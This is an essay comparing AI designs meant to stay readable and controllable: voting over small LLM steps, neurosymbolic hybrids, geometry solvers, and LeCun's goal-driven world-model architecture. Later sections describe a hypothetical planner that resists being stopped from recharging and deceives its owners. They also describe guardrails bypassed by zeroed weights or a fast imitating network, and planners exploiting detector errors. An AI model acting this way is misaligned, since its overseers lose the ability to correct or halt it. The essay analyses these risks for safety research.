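Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of finishing $n$ steps correctly is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. An error rate that would be good for an intern is therefore too high for a long procedure.

Voting can fix this. Instead of asking a model once, the scaffold asks it several times separately and accepts an answer when it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Let $p$ be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose for simplicity that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original has exactly $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$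 times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such pair, so

$$\frac{P(\text{right answer wins})}{P(\text{wrong answer wins})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

With $p = 0.99$, the odds in favour of a single vote are 99 to 1. With a required lead of three they are $99^3$, or about 970,000 to 1. The chance of completing the whole chain changes accordingly:

| Steps | No voting | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
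|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 36% | 99% |

If each vote is 99% accurate, it takes just over three votes on average for one answer to get three ahead, and the lead needed for a given overall reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The steps have to be small. If each voter had to carry out 1,000 steps before voting, only about one vote in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the scaffold would need an enormous number of attempts before any answer took the lead. A designer who wants reliability therefore has a reason to cut the work into pieces that a person could also check. Small steps help both readability and performance, which is unusual for a safety measure.

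Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model makes the same mistake nearly every time on a particular step, adding votes won't correct it.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this method on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In tests other researchers published in 2025, leading reasoning models usually managed up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

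The team, mostly at the technology company Cognizant, used a new language model call for each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move of another disk. The model had to return its move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passed to the next call. No call saw any earlier moves, which could have distracted the model.

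Before the full run, the team estimated error rates by testing several models on random steps. Small models that answer without long reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones, and adding disks did not make single steps noticeably harder. The team chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest estimated cost among the commercial models for a 95% chance of success. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. The team calculated that each step would need a lead of three votes.

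The scaffold also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The team added this rule because, in early trials, muddled reasoning often came with repetition or an answer in the wrong format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only the minimum three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell steeply with each further round.

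Step 10,241 shows how voting might have failed. It took 18 votes, far more than any other step, because the model kept misreading the same peg. The position lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, but in the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the first number in the peg's list for its top disk. Two of these replies chose the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so the scaffold counted them as different answers. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the team drew extra votes to check.

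Errors were not fully independent elsewhere either. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. When the team accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Discarding suspicious replies eliminated some of these shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues can't explain why a few steps were so much harder than others that looked just like them, as one would expect when every step relies on a black box.

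### Who decides what the steps are?

Meyerson and colleagues decided what counted as a step and put the strategy in every prompt. They say they did this to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether models can think of one. They add that models most often suggest this strategy when nobody gives them one. But they also acknowledge that the puzzle has a well-known solution that a short ordinary program can carry out. The models in the experiment had no tools, so they couldn't write and run such a program.

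In a smaller, preliminary experiment, the team let models divide up the work. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others solved those problems, and others voted on the proposed splits and answers. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a method that schoolchildren learn, and it's much harder to say what the steps are in diagnosing a rare disease or designing an experiment. Several ways of dividing the work may look equally sensible until one of them fails. Meyerson and colleagues ask whether some important problems have no workable division into small steps, or none that anyone could find at reasonable cost.

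Voting does not protect against a bad plan. If the strategy in the prompt were wrong, the system would still follow it without error, even with a million votes.

A record of small steps makes it easier to find where something went wrong, but nobody will read the whole record. At ten seconds a move, one person would need more than 2,900 hours to check the Hanoi run, or about a year and a half of full-time work. In practice, people would read samples or write a program to check that every move was legal. Such a program is easy to write for a puzzle but much harder for insurance claims.

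Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps could also make AI safer. Each model would have little information about the larger task and little influence over it, collusion between separate calls would be difficult, and small models may be less dangerous than large ones. This is plausible, but their experiments tested accuracy and did not include a deliberately deceptive model. All the voters in the Hanoi run were copies of the same model, so a harmful tendency shared by every copy could win every vote.

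Human labour is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power for designs like these in competing with ordinary AI. Voting multiplies the computation needed to run the system by three or four, and the multiple rises very slowly with the length of the task. The same scaffold can also use better models as they come out, so the design can benefit from other people's progress. But somebody has to work out the steps for every new kind of task, which a company selling a general agent can skip. Designers could have AI work out the steps, as Voyager did when it wrote its own programs, but then people have to understand a growing body of work that they did not write.

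A design made of readable steps looks most competitive where an organisation already has written procedures and needs to find out who or what made a mistake. Tax offices and hospital pharmacies might be good customers. Leahy and Alfour did not expect to win an open race to build the most capable systems. They assumed in their roadmap that the world would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, which is the choice ControlAI campaigns for.

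## Do hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning stay readable and competitive?

In Conjecture's designs, ordinary code calls a language model and uses its answers. Neurosymbolic hybrids usually join the two parts more tightly. A neural network turns raw data, such as a photograph, into symbols that people have named, and the system applies explicit rules to those symbols to get an answer. In many hybrids, the rules also help to train the network. It seems sensible to write rules for the parts people understand, such as arithmetic, and to use gradient descent for tasks nobody has written good rules for, such as recognising a handwritten 7.

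### A network that reads and a rule that adds

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming language in which logical rules can use a neural network's outputs as probabilities. Its introductory example is a program that adds two handwritten digits. For each image, a small network gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. One line of code, written by a person, defines the answer as the first digit plus the second.

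Let $p_1(i)$ be the probability that the first image shows the digit $i$, and $p_2(i)$ the same for the second image. There are six ways to make five, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0, so the program adds up their probabilities:

$$P(\text{sum} = 5) = \sum_{i=0}^{5} p_1(i)\, p_2(5-i)$$

Suppose the network gives the first image an 80% chance of being a 2 and a 20% chance of being a 3. It gives the second image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being a 2. The probability that the two digits add up to five is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 74%.

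Each training example consists of two images and their sum, without labels for the individual digits. The formula determines how to adjust the network. If the correct sum is 5, raising $p_1(2)$ by one percentage point raises the probability of that sum by 0.9 points, because the second image is probably a 3. Raising $p_1(3)$ by the same amount adds only 0.1 points. Gradient descent therefore pushes the network towards classifying the first image as a 2.

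Manhaeve and colleagues compared this program with an ordinary network that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. The hybrid learned faster and was more accurate. After they changed the rule to handle longer numbers, the hybrid could add three-digit numbers without further training. It was slightly less accurate on these because one misread digit makes the whole sum wrong, but the ordinary network could not do the longer sums at all.

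A user who doubts an answer can check whether the program misread a digit, as long as the network's "3" means a three. But Manhaeve and colleagues designed the logic and the network so that each is a black box to the other, and the addition rule adds whatever digits it receives.

### Right sums from wrong digits

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the network learns the wrong meanings. It defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the input that fits the training answers as well as any other but doesn't match the concepts the designers intended.

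A year later, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, used a very small example. The training set contains many images but only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Let $f(d)$ be the digit that the network reports when it sees a $d$. The first two sums force $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. The others require only that

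$$f(2) + f(3) = 5 \quad\text{and}\quad f(2) + f(4) = 6$$

These are two equations with three unknowns. If the network can report digits from 0 to 4, there are three solutions:

| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Total for 2 + 3 | Total for 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Nothing in the training favours the first row. If the network starts out reading 2s as 3s and 3s as 2s, training with the same formula that led it to read correctly in the earlier example will strengthen the mistake.

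The team trained three kinds of hybrid on these sums. All three got at least 90% of the sums right but identified only about 43% of the digits correctly, and they were very confident in their wrong answers. When the team paired the same digits in new ways, the hybrids got almost every sum wrong.

More varied training data would solve this problem, but only if the network reads each image separately. If the training set includes two 3s labelled 6, for example, then $f(3) + f(3) = 6$ and the network has to read a 3 as a 3. A network that sees both images at once can report any two digits with the right total, even when the training set contains every possible pair. In the 2023 experiments, between 83% and 100% of such networks learned a shortcut, compared with none of the networks that read the images one at a time.

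Hybrids that read the images separately can still misread the digits if the training data have gaps. Marconato and colleagues also trained hybrids on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Two of the three kinds scored 98 or 99 out of 100 on the sums, but all three scored below 1 on the digits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such failures to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two symbols leaves every answer unchanged, a hybrid can't learn from the answers which symbol is which.

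A more worrying case is a self-driving car whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights will stop at all the right times. But if somebody installs the same network in an ambulance, with an extra rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians in an emergency.

Marconato and colleagues found the same weakness in a hybrid trained on real driving scenes. It scored 71 out of 100 on choosing actions, but only 39 on recognizing the 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "obstacle", that its rules used to choose them. The hybrid was written in DeepProbLog, which guarantees that the chosen action obeys the rules. But the guarantee covers only the symbols, so a rule about stopping for pedestrians doesn't protect them if the pedestrian symbol doesn't respond to them. In a later overview, *Symbol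 Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn that shortcuts would undermine formal verification for this reason.

The designers of a trained hybrid know its rules before they run it, but they have to check afterwards whether the network uses its symbols to mean what they intended. This is a much smaller job than interpreting a whole language model. A few hundred labelled images are enough to find out whether a digit reader confuses 2s and 3s, whereas interpretability researchers have to find a language model's features before they can work out what each one means.

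### How to make the symbols mean what they say

The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. In the driving experiment, this raised the concept score from 39 to about 60, though the action score fell slightly, from 71 to 68. Labeling is expensive because people have to mark every pedestrian and traffic light, and hybrids are attractive partly because they can learn without such labels.

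A second task can sometimes replace the labels. Two numbers that add up to 5 could be 1 and 4, but if their product is 6, they must be 2 and 3. When Marconato and colleagues trained hybrids to give both the sum and the product, all three kinds scored above 98 on the digits. Most real problems, though, have no convenient second task.

BEARS, a method from 2024, leaves the shortcuts in place and tries to reveal them. It trains several networks that all give good answers but disagree as much as possible about the symbols. In the four-sum example, one network might read a 2 as a 3 and another as a 4, so averaging their predictions gives low confidence about 2s. They agree about 0s because the training data allow only one reading of them. BEARS roughly halved the gap between the hybrids' confidence in their digits and their accuracy. It also shows where labels would help most. In a test with coloured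 shapes, 50 well-chosen labels raised accuracy on concepts above 90%, while randomly chosen ones left it at about 75%. However, developers have to train five to ten networks, and sometimes more, instead of one.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) test another kind of shortcut. They give a network no labelled 6s, only the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it must be a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never recognising an upside-down 9, in which case it never learns what a 6 looks like. They report that tying each of the network's outputs to one exact logical statement greatly reduces both kinds of shortcut. In their version of the four-sum task, however, the rules require a total of 5 to come from a 2 and a 3. This is close to supplying labels, because the total reveals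 which digits are in the images.

Marconato and colleagues conclude in their overview, revised in August 2026, that changing the architecture alone won't prevent shortcuts, and that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that avoids the cost of labelling.

### Geometry, where the symbols have fixed meanings

Shortcuts arise because a network has to learn what the symbols mean. Hybrids have had their most famous successes in mathematics, where problems can be stated in a formal language whose terms already have exact meanings.

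Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It combines a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies the rules of geometry to the known facts until it can derive nothing new. If the engine has not reached the desired conclusion, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine runs again. For example, the task might be to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Adding the midpoint of the third side splits the triangle into two matching halves, and the engine can finish the proof. A useless suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, because the engine makes every deduction.

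DeepMind tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students. It solved 25, about one fewer than an average gold medallist. Without the language model, the engine solved 14, or 18 with hand-written advice about which points to add. In separate tests, the full system still solved 21 when DeepMind trained the language model on a fifth of the data, and 21 when the system tried less than 2% as many suggestions at once.

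These tests suggest that the language model was important but didn't need to be very good. Later work makes its contribution look smaller. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) revived an older technique that turns geometry into algebra. Purely symbolic programs reached the level of a silver medallist with very little computing power, and adding the algebraic technique to AlphaGeometry raised its score to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reported that adding points at random was enough to solve 25 problems. A better engine or more attempts might explain part of that result, so it doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's language model was useless. The paper's own system, HAGeo, chose points by simple rules of thumb and solved 28.

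Learned guidance may still matter for the hardest problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, which solved all 30 problems. It used a neural network to estimate how promising each partial solution was, which was crucial for the two most difficult problems.

The HAGeo team also had an IMO gold medallist check its proofs by hand, because AlphaGeometry had produced some erroneous ones, possibly due to software bugs. A deduction engine can produce wrong proofs if it is programmed incorrectly. But the proofs were readable enough for a person to find the errors, which is an advantage over a system that gives only an answer.

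DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024, compared with 54% for the original AlphaGeometry. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, credit a stronger language model, a faster engine and better search. They also extended the formal language, since more computing power doesn't help with a problem that the language can't express. This raised the share of expressible problems from 66% to 88%. If the original had solved the newly expressible problems at the same rate as the others, the extension alone would have raised its score to about 72%. On that rough estimate, more than half the improvement came from people extending the language.

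### From formal proofs to ordinary prose

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry2 handled geometry and a second DeepMind system, AlphaProof, handled algebra and number theory. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. People first translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. The two systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

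A year later, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores of 35 points from general language models. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limits and without a geometry engine or a translation into Lean. Harmonic, a company whose system does use Lean, also reported solving five of the six problems. Formal methods still worked, but they no longer gave hybrids a lead, and people still had to translate the problems.

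The comparison is a bit unfair to hybrids because a program can check a Lean proof in full, whereas a mathematician has to read a proof in English and may miss a gap. This hardly matters in a contest, where experts grade every paper anyway. It matters much more if an AI produces thousands of proofs about software safety. But general models can also write formal proofs, so a customer who wants machine checking may not need a specialised hybrid.

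### Puzzles that seemed to call for programs

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape, or to move each object until it hits a wall.

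The puzzles look ideal for program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that produces the right output for all the examples. The resulting program is readable and can be tested immediately against the examples. Chollet has long argued for combining this kind of search with deep learning. When he and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, language models scored close to zero.

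In September 2025, the programmer Jeremy Berman took the lead with about 29%. For the first version of the puzzles, he had asked a language model to write Python programs, kept the best ones and had the model improve them. For ARC-AGI-2 he used the same evolutionary method, but replaced the Python with instructions in plain English, because many of the new rules were awkward to express in code. His solutions were still readable, but a computer could no longer run them exactly, so another language model had to interpret them.

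Scaffolds and general models then overtook one another quickly. In December 2025, a small company called Poetiq reached 54% with a scaffold that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose, test and revise its solutions. That month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about the same without it. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a general model that spends a long time reasoning, had reached almost 85%.

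Searching, testing and revising clearly helped. But the models that gained the most were large general ones, which learned to do much of this inside their own reasoning, where people can't inspect it as they would a program. Scaffolds gave small teams a lead that lasted only until the next generation of models arrived.

### Does a language model with a code tool count as a hybrid?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known advocates of hybrids, thinks recent history has proved his side right. In July 2025 he published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. The models in the title, from OpenAI and xAI, do better on some tests when they can write and run code. Code is symbolic, so Marcus counts these systems as neurosymbolic, and he thinks the companies adopted the idea after years of dismissing it. He has since extended the argument to the software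 that companies build around their models, including Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. He says he doesn't see the change as a failure by the companies.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus returns to Apple's 2025 study, in which reasoning models failed to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with tall stacks. He had taken that failure as evidence that language models cannot replace good conventional algorithms. The puzzle illustrates his point well, since a short program can solve the same stacks. Belle and Marcus argue more broadly against the idea that scaling is all AI needs in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

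Richard Sutton disagrees. In an article in Scientific American, he says that his bitter lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The same article quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn.

Sutton and Marcus may both be right about code tools. A Python interpreter is symbolic, but it contains no expert knowledge of chess, leaves or traffic. The model, rather than its developers, writes the program for each task, and training can teach it when to do so. This makes a code tool a general method that benefits from more computing power, much as Sutton recommends. The success of such tools is therefore evidence for using symbols, but it is little evidence for hand-written rules.

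We also learn little from it about whether anyone understands the system. People write the addition rule in DeepProbLog and the rules of geometry in AlphaGeometry. But when a language model uses a code tool, an opaque network selects the problem, writes the program, chooses the data and accepts or rejects the result. Suppose a manager asks such a system whether a company pays men and women equally. The program may calculate the averages correctly but leave out everyone who works part-time. A careful reader could find and correct the line that excludes them, which would be much harder if the model had calculated the averages without a program. But the reader would not learn why the model left those people out, or what it will leave out next time. The system is a hybrid by Marcus's definition, but its designers know hardly more about how it will behave than about how the language model would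 behave alone.

### Hybrids made from ready-trained models

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, propose using a large general model to supply the symbols instead of training a special network for every hybrid. A human-written program would still do the reasoning. In a driving system, for instance, the general model would list the objects in the picture, and the program would apply the traffic rules.

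Using a general model might avoid many shortcuts. A specially trained network can learn any meaning for "pedestrian" that leads to the right final answer. A general model has already learned how people use the word, and it isn't retrained on the hybrid's final answers. It can still make mistakes, but it has no particular tendency to make the ones that lead the program to the right answer.

Stein and colleagues compared trained and prompted hybrids on five tasks. The best trained hybrids led by 11 percentage points on adding five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten arithmetic and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. The prompted hybrids led by 39 points on working out family relationships from a story and 15 on questions about pictures of simple objects. They also lost less accuracy when the team added faint noise to the images.

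The team then looked at questions that a trained hybrid had answered correctly and a prompted one had missed. In the family stories, the trained hybrid had never found the true relationships here, but had invented others that led the program to the right answer. In the picture questions, it had identified the objects correctly only 14% of the time. For the leaves, most people who looked at the photographs disagreed with its description of the edge and shape. Stein and colleagues call this "symbol hallucination". The term covers shortcuts and also cases where the program itself is faulty, so only false symbols produce the right answer.

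A higher score may therefore mean that a trained hybrid is less readable. The leaf result is less clear than the others because some features are hard to see in a photograph and the network may have picked up clues that people miss.

In tests, the hybrid that used programs stayed accurate as the family stories grew more complicated, while the same language model did worse when it reasoned in words. When a prompted hybrid got a picture question wrong, the team could see that it had misidentified the material of one green cylinder.

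These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap between the two approaches usually narrowed as the general models got larger. Stein and colleagues expect recognition to become a minor problem. They think the main remaining problem is deciding which symbols and which program a task needs. People can make those decisions for traffic rules or family trees, but that limits the system to subjects people have already worked out. If the language model makes the decisions instead, the system becomes more general and starts to resemble the code tools that Marcus praises.

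### How far hybrids can compete

A hybrid like DeepProbLog needs more computation as the task grows, because it has to consider every combination of symbols. Two digits have 100 possible combinations, and ten digits have 10 billion. For addition, a program can avoid this by keeping a running total and discarding the combinations that produced it. DeepProbLog looks for such shortcuts automatically, but not every set of rules allows them. Without a shortcut, the extra computation needed to keep the hybrid readable grows with the size of the problem, so the hybrid becomes less and less competitive.

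Human labour limits AlphaGeometry-style systems more than computing power does. HAGeo solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests in less than 20 seconds each, so a specialised program can use far less computing power than a giant model. But the work that went into a geometry engine doesn't help with biology or contract law, while people could immediately use the general models that won gold in 2025 in those fields.

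Prompted hybrids are the most likely to stay competitive, because they can switch to a better general model as soon as one appears, and running a short program takes almost no extra compute. Their readability is more limited. Anyone can check that the program applied the rules correctly to the symbols, but only further tests can show whether the symbols were right. That could be good enough for deciding who qualifies for a housing benefit, where the law already supplies the rules and a claimant can point out that the system misread a payslip. It is much less useful for scientific research, where much of the work is deciding what the symbols should be.

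## Does a learned world model with built-in goals make an AI controllable?

Yann LeCun proposes letting a network learn its own model of the world and having people write only the goals, whereas in a hybrid people also choose the symbols. He set out this design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) while at Meta, and has since left to build it at his own company.

### The parts of the design

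A perception module turns camera images and other signals into a state, which is a long list of numbers describing the current situation. The world model predicts the state that would follow a given action. A cost module gives each state a single score, which LeCun calls discomfort, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total discomfort.

The cost has two parts. Designers write the intrinsic cost, and no later training can change it. For a robot, it might rise when the battery runs low or something presses too hard on an arm. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints", which would serve as guardrails. The other part, the critic, is a network that learns from experience to estimate how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. For a plan that leads through states $s_1$ to $s_T$, the total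 is

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\text{intrinsic cost}(s_t) + \text{critic}(s_t)\right]$$

LeCun thinks writing an objective is much easier than writing out the behaviour that achieves it. A fixed routine fails when something unexpected happens, but a planner can look for another way to achieve the objective.

### One planning cycle

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward, and a patient is walking slowly down the corridor ahead of it. The actor proposes three plans of two steps each. The world model predicts the state after every step, and the cost module adds up the costs. The guardrail charges 100 if the robot would come within half a metre of a person. All the numbers here are invented:

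| Plan | Battery | Critic | Guardrail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the patient | 2 | 3 | 100 | 105 |
| Take the side corridor | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait for the patient to move | 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 |

Without the guardrail, the robot would choose to squeeze past, with a total of 5. With it, the robot chooses the side corridor. It takes only the first step of that plan, then looks again and repeats the cycle. It also stores the states and their costs, which later help to train the critic. Control engineers have planned this way for decades, but in LeCun's version the machine learns the world model from data.

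The size of the penalty matters because the system adds the costs together. If the guardrail added 4 instead of 100, the total for squeezing past would be 9 and the robot would do it. Designers can avoid this by banning such plans outright. But even a ban fails if the world model's prediction is wrong. If it predicts that the patient will step aside, the plan triggers neither the penalty nor the ban, and the robot squeezes past.

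### Prediction in an abstract space

A world model could predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel, but it would waste much of its effort on details that nobody can predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun prefers what he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a video into a list of numbers called a representation. Another, the predictor, has to work out the representation of parts of the video that it can't see. If $x$ is a clip with some patches removed and $y$ is the complete clip, training reduces the difference

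$$\left\| P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|$$

over the missing patches. Here $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without some precaution, the encoder could give every clip the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect and useless. The slow copy helps to prevent this, because training never adjusts it directly to make the predictor's job easier.

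The encoder can therefore ignore the leaves and keep what helps with prediction, such as the path of a moving ball. But nobody decides what the numbers it produces stand for. The largest system of this kind that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used to control a robot in *V-JEPA 2* turns each frame into 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers, almost twice as many as the frame has colour values. If a model predicts video, a person can watch the prediction and see the robot bump into the patient, but they can't do this with a JEPA's prediction, which is another 360,448 numbers.

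This makes the hospital guardrail hard to write. Designers can't define "within half a metre of a person" in code using those numbers, so they would have to train another network to recognise the situation from labelled examples. The guardrail could then fail in the same way as a hybrid that labels pedestrians as red lights.

LeCun also wants a world model to represent several possible futures, such as a car going left or right at a fork. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 predicts only one future for each action. A guardrail that checks only the most likely future would miss a less likely one in which the patient stumbles into the robot's path.

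### The claim that it is controllable

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that AI systems should be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a statement with a fuller version of this view. The post doesn't make clear who wrote the statement, but the statement uses LeCun's term "objective-driven AI". According to the statement, language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. The statement proposes giving AI goals and making it unable to do anything except fulfil them within its guardrails. It describes this as the exact opposite of Yoshua Bengio's advice, which is to build AI without goals.

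While the actor is planning, the claim is true almost by definition, since the actor chooses the plan that best meets its goals out of those it has found. That is an advantage over a chatbot, whose training only makes bad answers less likely.

But the claim omits two gaps in LeCun's 2022 design. Planning is slow, so he lets the system train a faster network to imitate the planner's choices. When that network chooses an action, the system consults neither the world model nor the costs, so no guardrail checks the action. The design also includes a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task and sets the weight of each intrinsic cost. If the configurator gives a guardrail a weight of zero, the guardrail has no effect, even if nobody can rewrite it. Designers could keep the guardrails' weights constant and check the faster network's actions too, though the checks would lose some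 of the speed the network provides.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that such a system would minimise its costs, but objects that nobody knows which costs to write. He points out in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun's paper gives only a few phrases to the matter.

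Some of the built-in goals LeCun suggests would work against human control. A robot that is penalized for a low battery can reduce its expected penalty by making sure nobody can stop it recharging. A capable planner might do this in ways its owners would not like, such as deceiving them. Removing that goal wouldn't help much, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and without interference.

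LeCun also suggests costs that would make an AI kind, such as a cost for seeing people in pain. Byrnes imagines engineers building one by paying people to score video frames for how happy the humans in them look, training a network to predict the scores, then freezing it and installing it as an intrinsic cost. That network would give excellent scores to a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the machine. Byrnes doesn't predict this outcome, but offers it as one of countless cases in which the scores would not match what the engineers intended.

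Searching over many plans makes such errors much more likely to matter. Suppose a detector wrongly clears one dangerous plan in a thousand. If a planner compares 8,000 plans and half of them are dangerous, about four dangerous plans will get through. If those four are also the quickest, the planner will choose one of them. The critic can also make errors, because it has to estimate the cost of situations unlike any it was trained on, and the planner will favour plans whose cost the critic underestimates.

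One reader replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's state as input rather than raw video. Byrnes thought this might help a little, but people would then have to label states they can't read. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its numbers may change while the cost function applied to them stays fixed. Another reader suggested training networks to translate the states into ordinary language, which would help if people could trust the translations.

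Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans as a remedy, but the simplest versions would stop an AI from learning or inventing anything new. He still thinks a solution probably exists, because some people are kind and he guesses that the human equivalent of an intrinsic cost would fit in a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code. He wants researchers to find that solution before they get the rest of the design working.

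LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply by another reader, suggests changes to meet the objections. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports LeCun's general view that careful engineering and regulation can make AI safe, as they have made flying safe. He has also argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a wish to dominate, but Byrnes's battery example requires only a cost to minimize and a good planner. The comparison with flying is a stronger argument, but aircraft engineers learned a lot from crashes, and a planner that could deceive its owners might not leave them a chance to correct it.

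### What LeCun's team built

V-JEPA 2 tests the world model, the part of the design that LeCun considered hardest. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. They used no labels for which task the arm was doing or whether an attempt had succeeded.

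The team gave the robot a goal by showing it a photograph of the result they wanted. For each movement, the planner sampled 800 random actions, kept those whose predicted results were closest to the photograph, and sampled 800 more around them. It did ten rounds of this, or 8,000 candidates, in about 16 seconds.

The team ran the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It compared the results with those of Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations. These are average success rates, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory:

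| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at placing a box than at just grasping one, but with so few trials, some of these differences may be chance. The comparison with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts video, supports LeCun's case for abstract prediction. With Cosmos, planning took four minutes per movement and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task.

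The system still needed a lot of help. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final stage, because prediction errors accumulate over longer plans.

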